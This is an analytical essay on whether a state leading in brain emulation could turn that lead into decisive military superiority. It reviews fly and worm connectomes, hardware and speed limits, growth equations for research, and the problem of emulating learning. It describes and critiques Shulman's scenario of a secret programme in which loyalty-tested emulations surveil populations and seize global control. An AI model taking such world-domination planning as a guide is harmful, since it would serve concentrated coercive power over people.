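# Turning a lead in brain emulation into military and technological superiority

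## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know first?

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the functions of a particular person's brain closely enough to think, learn and work as that person would. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Emulation matters for strategy because an emulated person would be software, which, as 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* points out, people can copy or run faster. With enough computing power, a state that had emulated one good missile engineer could put a thousand of them to work at once (parallel copies). It could also give one of them ten years of thinking time in a single calendar year (a serial speedup).

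Since at least 2008, a few writers have argued that the state that leads in brain emulation could use its lead to gain a military position that no rival could challenge. Every step of the argument is conditional, and the technology it starts from exists only in crude form, for insects and worms.

### What it takes to make one

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This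 difference accounts for most of an emulation's value to a weapons programme, which needs an engineer's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, not just an imitation of the engineer's writing.

Emulating a brain has three parts. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in living animals, because wiring alone does not reveal how the cells behave. They then map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. They preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, the researchers write equations for the neurons and the synapses (the junctions between them), tune the equations to match the recordings, and connect the model to a real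 or virtual body.

For a human subject, the recordings are the difficult part. No method yet records more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn in small animals how to predict a brain's function from its structure, then apply that knowledge to maps of larger brains.

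### Where the science stands in December 2026

The largest finished map is the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which an international consortium published on 3 September 2026. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had released it as a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the previous October. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is also the first fly map to include an intact neck connecting the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

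A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a working model needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, mostly omits these details. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same parameters, based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and set a single global constant by trial and error. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that the model has 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Despite its simplifications, the model correctly predicted how feeding and grooming circuits respond.

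That success suggests that much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring, but the result may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that fly brains are much alike, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A state that scanned a physicist would want what the physicist had learned.

Public claims have gone beyond these results. In early March 2026 the head of Eon Systems seemingly confirmed that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to the research non-profit Carboncopies. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and described a work in progress built on other groups' published models. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga raised the most damaging objection in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Eon had used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward,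 to make the virtual fly walk, and Turaga thought that any random network trained this way might walk too. If so, the walking is no evidence that the model has captured anything about a fly's brain. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The September map prompted another round of demonstrations, with virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with published code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

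The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The brain component of the leading worm simulation still covers only 136 of those neurons. It also cannot learn, because its connection strengths never change, as the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains. The essay treats learning as the main uncertainty in brain emulation. Scientists understand well how a neuron responds from one millisecond to the next, but the way synapses change over hours and days depends on molecular machinery that nobody can yet watch at work in an intact brain, since the microscopes that resolve synapses need dead tissue. An emulation that lacked the rules for these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not work as a researcher because it would not remember the previous day's experiment.

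In mammals, the mapping itself has barely begun. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole, and contains some 120,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

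Estimates of when a human emulation might arrive are rough. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a full synaptic map of a human brain as far beyond present technical and economic reach. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more optimistic about cost. It looks at expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. With faster optics, it estimates, about 16,000 microscopes could scan one human brain in a year, for perhaps $4 billion. By its estimate, the first human emulation would take about a year or more even with superintelligent AI doing all the thinking, because tissue has to soak, neurons have to grow, and the work has to be done on a mouse first. It also predicts that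 general AI will probably arrive before any of this happens, in which case a lead in emulation might matter much less.

The scanning estimate affects the military argument because it means a state's emulated workforce would probably begin as many copies of very few people. Copies of an emulated person would be quick to make, but scanning each new person would take another year on 16,000 microscopes, and with present methods that person would have to be dead.

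### The claim in its strong form

The usual term for this kind of superiority is a "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means technological and other advantages great enough for complete domination of the world, even if every rival combines against the holder. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The reply seems right, because a monopoly on a new weapon falls well short of domination while the weapons are few and the opponent is large.

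In November 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, the researcher Carl Shulman described how a lead in emulation might give a country military and technological superiority. He did so in comments on a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints. In his scenario, a leading nation with a large share of the world's computers develops emulation in a secret crash programme. It scans only people with high intelligence, relevant expertise and proven loyalty, and it tests the loyalty of the resulting emulations exhaustively, even destroying copies in the process. It then fills its server farms with these emulations, running at various speeds. Some control military robots and vehicles, some watch the human population, and the rest do research, at first on making emulations cheaper and better. Shulman imagined them working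 a thousand or a million times faster than people and putting in billions of person-years of skilled labour. That labour lets them build new infrastructure within days and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet.

Shulman expected a government to control brain emulation even if a company developed it first, because he thought no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave it in private hands.

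Shulman's scenario needs more support on two points, nuclear weapons and loyalty. He noted that a foreign attack on the leading state would mean nuclear war, "as it would today", so the leader would be safe while it prepared. But the same threat protects its rivals, and Shulman moved from research to world control without explaining how the leader would get past their missiles. On loyalty, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took part in the debate, warned that emulations would keep ordinary human feelings, including resentment of exploitation, and might slowly go insane in the same way. Shulman's remedy was to restore them regularly from saved copies. That would limit the drift but also erase what each emulation had learned since the save, unless someone found a way to keep the knowledge without the drift.

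In a post on the same day Shulman wrote down why the research might feed on itself. Let $s$ be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations. Let $h$ be the computing hardware the project has, and $e$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Knowledge grows at a rate equal to the number of emulated researchers at work, and better knowledge lets the same hardware run more of them. The speed of this loop depends on how efficiency, $e(s)$, changes with knowledge, $s$. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, so that $e = ks$, knowledge doubles every $\ln 2/(hk)$ years, where $h$ is the amount of hardware. A government that gives the project ten times the hardware then cuts the doubling time to a tenth. If the easy improvements run out and efficiency levels off, knowledge grows only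 linearly, though more hardware still makes it grow faster. Nobody can say which case is closer to the truth, since there is no human emulation to improve. Even if the loop works, it produces more researchers on the same hardware, and turning their work into weapons is a further step.

A 2011 extended abstract by Shulman and Armstrong addresses that step for advanced AI in general, not emulation specifically. They doubted that any particular weapon would be decisive. Drones, for example, do little to upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can still deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They thought the advantage would come from the pace of development. A rival only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. They thought a gap that large was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm nuclear rivals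 than a single generation of weapons was to be decisive against the previous one. For illustration, if the leader's research ran at twenty times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of normal progress. They compared these likelihoods but did not estimate the probability that the leader could disarm its rivals. Applying their reasoning to emulation also assumes that emulated scientists could speed up weapons research by a similar factor.

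Hanson thought that fierce competition and information leaks would keep the leading project from getting much more than a year ahead of its rivals, too small a lead to take over the world. He also did not see emulation as a winner-take-all technology or a special cause of war, because he expected firms and nations to adopt it to save money, as they do with other inventions that cut costs.

### The steps the argument needs

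Put together, the strong claim is a chain of six steps:

1. The leading state can run enough emulations, fast enough, to outweigh its rivals' human experts. (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts one emulation at real-time speed at tens of thousands of top AI chips.)
2. All that extra thinking makes weapons research much faster, even though experiments and tests take time of their own.
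3. The research ends in weapons that work, and factories turn them out in quantity.
4. The lead lasts until those weapons are in service.
5. The weapons overcome rivals' nuclear forces, including the second-strike force, meaning the warheads a state expects to survive an attack and be able to fire in reply.
6. No rival attacks first, while it still can.

Any step can fail even if the others hold. A state might have a million emulated physicists waiting to use a single test range, or a powerful new arsenal but no way to find its rivals' submarines. A long chain of steps is also less likely to hold than it seems. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 26 percent of the time.

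The steps affect one another, though. Faster research would bring the weapons sooner and make each month of the lead worth more. It would also give rivals who noticed it a stronger reason to attack early.

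## How many emulations could run, and how fast?

The size of a state's emulated workforce depends on the cost of running one emulation in real time, meaning that the emulated person experiences one hour for each hour of computing. The most detailed public estimate, from the 2026 LessWrong essay on emulation and the AI transition, is that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the central figure. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI data centres. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation that needs 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year if run continuously.

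An AI model wrote most of the appendix containing the hardware arithmetic, so the figures need checking. Most of them hold up, but the central figure rests on an untested assumption. Without that assumption, the cost is at or above the top of the range.

### What one emulation needs

The appendix builds on two brain models whose computing requirements Zanichelli and colleagues estimated. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five electrically separate compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly after use. Nobody knows whether either model is detailed enough to emulate a human brain. A 2008 roadmap for the field gave a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second for a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware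 requirements "radically uncertain".

The essay uses the detailed model, which needs $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second to simulate 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses at 10,000 time steps per second. Synapses account for 98 percent of those operations. An H100's general-purpose circuits perform $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, so the raw requirement is about 209,000 chips.

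Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a cluster like xAI's Colossus could run the model, and they estimate that its 100,000 H100s can perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. That is the peak rate of the chips' tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, the main operation in AI training. The essay's author improves on this source by assuming that a brain simulation cannot use tensor cores, because brain wiring is sparse and irregular. On its general-purpose circuits, the same cluster can perform $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, about half of what the model needs.

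The author then makes three adjustments:

- Both model brains leave out long-term learning, so neither could form a new memory. Adding it roughly doubles the computing and the memory.
- A cortical neuron fires perhaps one to five times a second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it.
- Storing most quantities as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers doubles the speed and saves about a third of the memory.

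Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven programs to cut the total by several orders of magnitude, even for the detailed model. The essay estimates a factor of 10 to 50. The arithmetic supports the lower estimate, because the program still has to update every neuron at every step, and neurons account for 2 percent of the original work. Even if the synapses required no computation, the total would fall less than fiftyfold.

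After these adjustments, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but one emulation needs about 44,000 H100s to hold its data. The state of every synapse has to stay in fast memory whether or not the synapse is active, which takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The essay's lower figures depend on pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. By the essay's own account, nobody has validated this for a detailed brain simulation. Pruning might also remove some of what made the person worth scanning. If the variables that govern learning need full precision, the memory requirement rises to 4.5 petabytes.

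| Assumption | Fast memory | H100s needed to hold it | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| No pruning, learning variables at full precision | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 | $112,000 |

The essay rounds the first three rows to 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 chips. Newer chips have more memory. An Nvidia Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 could hold an unpruned emulation.

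Other work supports this rough estimate of the hardware needed. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) describes a simulation of 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs (the H100 is a GPU) and estimates that a whole human brain would take tens of thousands. Some existing machines are about big enough. On paper, the American supercomputer El Capitan could hold one emulation, since it has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and does 1.7 × $10^{18}$ operations per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

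Whether such a machine would keep up with real time is much less clear. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) described a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The neurons were simple points, the program drew individual connections at random to fit statistics from brain scans, and nothing in the model could learn, so it was not an emulation of anyone. Because the synapses were random and fixed, the program could recreate them from a formula when needed instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a compressed index together cut memory use to 22 percent of the usual amount. Recreating synapses this way would not work for an emulation, because no formula generates what a particular person has learned.

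The run sustained 24 petaflops (24 × $10^{15}$ operations per second), about 1 percent of the peak capacity of the nodes it used. The essay's central case needs its 20,000 chips to sustain about 23 percent of their peak just to reach real time. Detailed neurons involve more arithmetic for each piece of data fetched, so they should keep the chips busier than simple ones, but the gap is still large. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that an earlier human-scale run on 14,012 GPUs took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity in simplified neurons firing seven times a second on average. The essay gives a slower figure, about 1/120 of real time, for a later version of that work.

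### Why speed has a ceiling

Simulators advance in steps, usually of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. In each step, every chip updates its own neurons, records which of them fired, and sends that information to the chips that hold the receiving neurons. The chips then have to synchronise, because if one ran ahead, its neurons would miss signals that should already have reached them. Adding chips can spread out the work within a step, but the next step still cannot start until the current one is finished.

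A serial speedup therefore squeezes the time available for each step. An emulation running at $v$ times real time has to complete a step in

$$t_{\text{step}} = \frac{100}{v} \text{ microseconds.}$$

In the essay's central case, each of the 20,000 chips holds 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for the synapses and messages. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update even the neurons. The essay's ceiling of about five times real time follows from these limits. That ceiling looks generous, because the 11-microsecond figure is for chips running at their peak rate. At half that rate, the neurons alone would take 23 microseconds, and the emulation could not reach five times real time.

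A richer project could shorten the 11 microseconds by spreading each emulation over more chips, but extra chips would not remove every delay. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to speed up a standard test circuit, a model of the 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses under one square millimetre of cortex. To run at a hundred times real time, a simulation must finish each step in one microsecond. Launching a new batch of instructions on a GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one leading simulator launches four batches per step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time. Sending a message between machines takes another 0.5 to 5 microseconds, depending on the age of the network.

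The test circuit has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain, but even it is hard to speed up. The record, set in October 2026, is 22.7 times real time. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, reached it with four Graphcore chips, which keep their memory right beside their processors. With eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time at best, because the circuit was light enough that keeping everything close together mattered more than having extra processors. Each chip has less than a gigabyte of this memory, so an unpruned emulation would need nearly four million chips.

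These are the limits of present machines, and some will probably change. Senk and colleagues think ordinary processors will struggle to reach ten times real time on the test circuit without major progress in algorithms, but specialised digital chips could plausibly reach a hundred times. The analogue BrainScaleS system, whose circuits physically behave like neurons, runs at 10,000 times real time, though only a scaled-down version of the test circuit fits on it. Its current chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 131,072 synapses, so a human brain would take about 1.3 billion chips.

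The brain's slow signals make communication between chips a little easier. In the Shenzhen run, signals between processes had an average of 76 steps to arrive, so Feng and colleagues sent messages in the background. If an emulation kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip, distant chips could synchronise less often.

Shulman wrote in 2008 about an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, each simulation step would last a tenth of a microsecond, which is less time than a modern network takes to deliver one message. It is more reasonable to assume that the first emulations would run at one to five times real time.

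### From a few thousand to tens of millions

The essay relies on a forecast that the world's stock of AI computing will reach 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. At 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, the stock of 100 million could run 5,000 emulations if it were used for nothing else, or about 2,300 without pruning. A state that devoted 1 percent of that stock to the project could run about 50, or about 23 without pruning.

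Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that $10^{15}$ operations per second are probably enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs. That is about a 14,000th of what the detailed model needs before any savings. At that rate, each mind would need 15 H100s if the software has to use the general-purpose circuits, or one H100 if it can use the tensor cores at full rate. The same 100 million chips would then run between about 7 million and 100 million minds, with tens of millions if the tensor cores work at a realistic fraction of their peak.

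So the size of the workforce is uncertain by a factor of several thousand or more, and the two ends of the range measure different things. Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks, not to reproduce a particular brain. A mind that fitted on one H100 would have about one bit of storage for every 270 synapses in the original brain, so it would have to do the person's work without reproducing that brain in detail.

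One possible shortcut is distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the full emulation. The essay's author guesses that this might work for predicting the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident that it would work for how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over the months a research project takes. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, a network that matched only the behaviour would be a simulation, not an emulation. A plan that calls for tens of millions of emulated engineers assumes that somebody has already found such a shortcut.

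The number would also depend on when emulation arrived. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios and calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run in each when emulation first became possible. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, the money would run at most one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had become cheaper in the meantime, and the money would often run hundreds of emulations and sometimes billions. The inputs were largely Sandberg's own guesses, but the mechanism is sound. It also fits the situation in 2026, when a computer of about the right size exists but the rules by which synapses learn are still unknown.

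Sandberg assumed, however, that memory would be plentiful long before processing power was, and current estimates suggest the reverse. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, which has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. If memory grew at that pace for another twenty years, a leading supercomputer of the mid-2040s would hold several hundred emulations, a large increase but far fewer than the millions that the growth in processing power alone would suggest.

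### Speed or copies

A state with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between many parallel copies and fewer, faster ones. Suppose that $N$ copies run at $v$ times real time, and that their joint research output is

$$\text{output} = N^{\lambda} v .$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. A hundred researchers get a hundred times as much done as one if $\lambda = 1$, but only ten times as much if $\lambda = 0.5$, because they duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time explaining themselves. The formula applies no such penalty to speed, since one person thinking twice as fast finishes in half the time.

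The table shows how many copies ($N$) could run at each speed ($v$) when $N \times v = 100$, assuming the computing power needed is proportional to copies times speed. The numbers are illustrative.

| | 100 copies at speed 1 | 20 copies at speed 5 | 10 copies at speed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 40 | 55 | 63 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the best choice is the fewest copies at the highest speed the hardware allows. Similarly, Senk and colleagues say that in their own work, running many brain simulations in parallel often can't replace running one quickly, because a researcher needs the result of one before deciding what to try next.

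The memory limit makes the case for speed stronger than the table suggests. An emulation needs 20,000 or 44,000 chips just to fit in memory, and at real-time speed those chips are partly idle. Running it faster, up to the ceiling, therefore needs hardly any extra hardware. If the ceiling is five times real time, the machines that hold 100 emulations can run all 100 at that speed, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the output is 50 instead of 10. A state would presumably run every researcher as fast as it could and then add copies as chips became available.

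By the same formula, a rival would need $N v^{1/\lambda}$ human experts to match the output of $N$ emulations running at speed $v$. If the 100 million chips ran 5,000 emulations at speed 5, they would equal 25,000 human experts at $\lambda = 1$ and 125,000 at $\lambda = 0.5$. With 1 percent of the chips, 50 emulations could run at the same speed and would equal between 250 and 1,250 experts. These figures assume that everyone works on the same problem, that emulations are as able as the people they compete with, and that nobody has to wait for an experiment.

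The result depends heavily on $\lambda$, and the evidence on it is weak. The economist Charles Jones introduced the exponent into growth theory in 1995 to allow for duplicated research. In his model, knowledge $A$ grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi},$$

up to a constant, where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\varphi$ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, knowledge settles into growth at the rate $\lambda n / (1 - \varphi)$. Long-run data therefore reveal only the ratio $\lambda/(1 - \varphi)$. An economy with $\lambda = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$ grows exactly as fast in the long run as one with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 0.5$. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, research in the first economy would go a hundred times faster at once, and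 in the second only ten times.

There is no historical example of a sudden hundredfold increase in research effort to learn from. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Even at 5 percent, a hundredfold increase would take about 94 years.

$\lambda$ might also be different for emulations than for people. Copies of the same few individuals would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower it. But copies who know exactly how their colleagues think might divide up the work with less discussion. Nobody has data on either effect.

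Copies work well for some jobs whatever the value of $\lambda$ in research. A search that divides cleanly, such as checking a million lines of code for flaws, has a $\lambda$ close to 1, so copies are as good as speed. Guard duty needs someone watching each camera at all times, and a guard who thinks five times faster still watches one corridor in real time. A state with many separate projects also loses less work to duplication. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred emulations at real-time speed produce 10 units of output on one project, but 100 units if each has its own project.

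### Could emulated researchers make emulations cheaper?

The estimates so far assume a fixed cost per emulation. Shulman's 2008 post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* argued that emulated researchers would lower that cost themselves. The post models growth as $ds/dt = h \cdot e(s)$, where $s$ is knowledge, $h$ is hardware and $e$ is the number of researchers per unit of hardware. Shulman claimed that steady doubling would require a different $e(s)$ for each amount of hardware. Much less hardware would make progress very slow, and ten times more would set off "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". A reader of the post asked for an explanation of this with equations.

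Let efficiency rise as a power of knowledge, $e = s^r$, and let knowledge start at $s_0$. For $r = 1$ the solution is

$$s(t) = s_0 e^{ht},$$

where $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718. For any other $r$ it is

$$s(t) = \left[ s_0^{\,1-r} + (1-r)\,ht \right]^{\frac{1}{1-r}} .$$

There are three kinds of growth:

- If $r$ is below 1, knowledge grows without limit but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At $r = 0.5$ it takes 1.4 times as long.
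- If $r$ equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at the finite time $t^* = s_0^{\,1-r} / [(r-1)h]$. This is an explosion in the strict sense, although a real project would hit some physical limit first.

In both solutions, $h$ appears only multiplied by $t$, so ten times the hardware gives the same curve ten times faster. The table shows how long knowledge takes to grow a thousandfold. One unit of time is how long the first workforce, on the smaller hardware, would take to double its starting knowledge if efficiency never improved.

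| | Hardware 1 | Hardware 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.5$ | 61 | 6.1 |
| $r = 1$ | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| $r = 2$ | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Shulman's claim is wrong as stated. Steady doubling requires $r = 1$ however much hardware a project has, and adding hardware can't turn slowing growth into explosive growth. A hardware threshold would require another term in the equation, such as one for knowledge going out of date. If $r = 1$ and a fixed share of knowledge were lost each year, a project below a certain size would make no progress, while a larger one would keep growing.

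A weaker version of the claim still holds. Human researchers also add to knowledge, and with more hardware the emulations outnumber them sooner. A tenfold increase in pace could also matter a great deal in a race. If the doubling time fell from ten months to one, the change might look much like an explosion to a rival.

The equation also assumes that copies work together perfectly, which is to say that $\lambda = 1$. With duplication it becomes

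$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \left(h\,s^{r}\right)^{\lambda} = h^{\lambda} s^{r\lambda} .$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, ten times the hardware speeds up progress only 3.2-fold, and an explosion needs $r\lambda$ to exceed 1, so $r$ must be above 2. The project could avoid some of this loss by using better software to run emulations faster instead of running more of them, but only up to the speed ceiling.

Nobody has measured $r$ for emulation software, and the history of the test circuit gives mixed hints. On ordinary processors and GPUs, simulation speed has mostly tracked each new generation of chips, which suggests that software has contributed less. But between 2018 and 2019, programmers made SpiNNaker, a machine built for brain simulation, run the circuit twenty times faster. They used the same type of chip and twice as many boards, so most of the gain came from spreading the work better. In 2008 Hanson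 expected a similar pattern for emulations, with several orders of magnitude of easy savings at first and harder ones soon after. In the model, this means $r$ starts high and then drops.

Efficiency may also have limited room to improve. Cutting the requirement from 20,000 chips per mind to the 15 implied by Carlsmith's estimate would take a roughly 1,300-fold improvement, or about ten doublings. Carlsmith's estimate is not a strict lower limit, but nothing yet shows that an emulation could run on as few as 15 chips.

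Shulman's loop also starts late, because it begins when an emulation costs less than a comparable human researcher. An emulation costs $40,000 an hour and a senior professional about $200, so the emulation's cost has to fall 200-fold, or 40-fold if it runs at five times real time. A government could start sooner by paying the difference, but its workforce would be correspondingly smaller. Otherwise human researchers and cheaper chips have to bring the price down first. If better software alone lowered the price, it would use up five to eight of the ten doublings before the loop began. The emulated researchers could then increase their own numbers by a factor of between 7 and 33.

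## Would early, costly and imperfect emulations have military uses?

Early emulations would have a few military uses, mostly in jobs where a state cannot hire the person it needs at any wage. The first ones would probably number in the tens, run at one to five times real time and cost about $40,000 an hour each. They might be unable to form lasting memories, or have slightly impaired judgement.

Max Schons, a physician who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he guesses that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, and allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. A generic brain would know nothing about warhead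 design, and would have almost no military use unless it could learn. If it could, its owners could educate it, but twenty years of upbringing at five times real time would take four years and cost about $1.4 billion in computing. A ministry that wanted expertise straight away would have to emulate a particular expert, which is harder.

### Why learning is harder to reproduce than thinking

Zanichelli and colleagues report that two fairly simple models fit laboratory data well for changes in a synapse that fade within seconds. The changes that store memories last for hours or longer, and the models of them are much worse. Most start from Hebb's rule, under which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In a common refinement, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires after.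 Simple versions of this refinement fail when neurons fire in bursts.

Hebb's rule is also unstable. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. Take a neuron with one constant input and a synapse of strength $w$, and measure the neuron's firing rate in units that make it equal to $w$. Under Hebb's rule alone, $dw/dt = \eta w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the synapse grows exponentially. A classic remedy, Oja's rule, subtracts a term that rises with the firing rate. If that term responds to a running average $\bar{y}$ of recent firing, the rule becomes

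$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta w \left(1 - \bar{y}^2\right).$$

When the average follows the firing closely, $w$ settles at 1. When the averaging time is longer than $1/(8\eta)$, an eighth of the learning time, the synapse overshoots and oscillates.

Larger networks can fail completely. In simulations with a learning rule fitted to experiments, the correction that keeps activity stable had to act within seconds to minutes, or activity grew out of control. Zenke and Gerstner think this limit could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but probably not by a hundred. The best-studied correction in real neurons, which rescales all of a cell's synapses together, takes hours to days, so real brains must also have a faster one. Zenke and Gerstner suggest candidates, but an emulation would need to include the right one.

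An emulation would also need many different learning rules. *The diversity of the plasticitome* (Chou, Dudek and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the rule depends on the type of synapse, the type of cell and the state of the body. In visual cortex, one pattern of paired firing strengthened the connections between pyramidal cells but weakened those from pyramidal cells to basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours. In another experiment, diabetes turned strengthening into weakening in the part of the cortex that handles touch. An emulation might therefore need a model of the body's chemistry too. Nobody has charted these rules systematically, partly because the usual methods measure so few synapses at a time.

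The software is also behind. According to *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026), brain simulators typically keep the wiring fixed while they update the neurons, and one of them only recently gained a flexible way to program the growth and loss of connections on GPUs.

### What a faulty rule would do to a mind

An emulation that underwent no lasting changes would resemble a person with severe amnesia. If its synapses strengthened too readily, it would probably have something like a seizure.

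An autoimmune disease gives some idea of what a fault at the synapse can do. It causes neurons to withdraw NMDA receptors from their synapses in response to antibodies. *Seizure As the Sentinel Event* describes the NMDA receptor as a coincidence detector, which responds when a chemical signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active. Patients develop psychiatric symptoms, seizures, memory loss and trouble with language, according to *Anti-N-Methyl-D-aspartate Receptor Encephalitis*. The receptors carry some ordinary signals as well as supporting learning, so the disease doesn't show what happens when only learning fails. Most patients recover with treatment, which suggests that an emulation with a similar fault might be repairable if its makers could find the fault.

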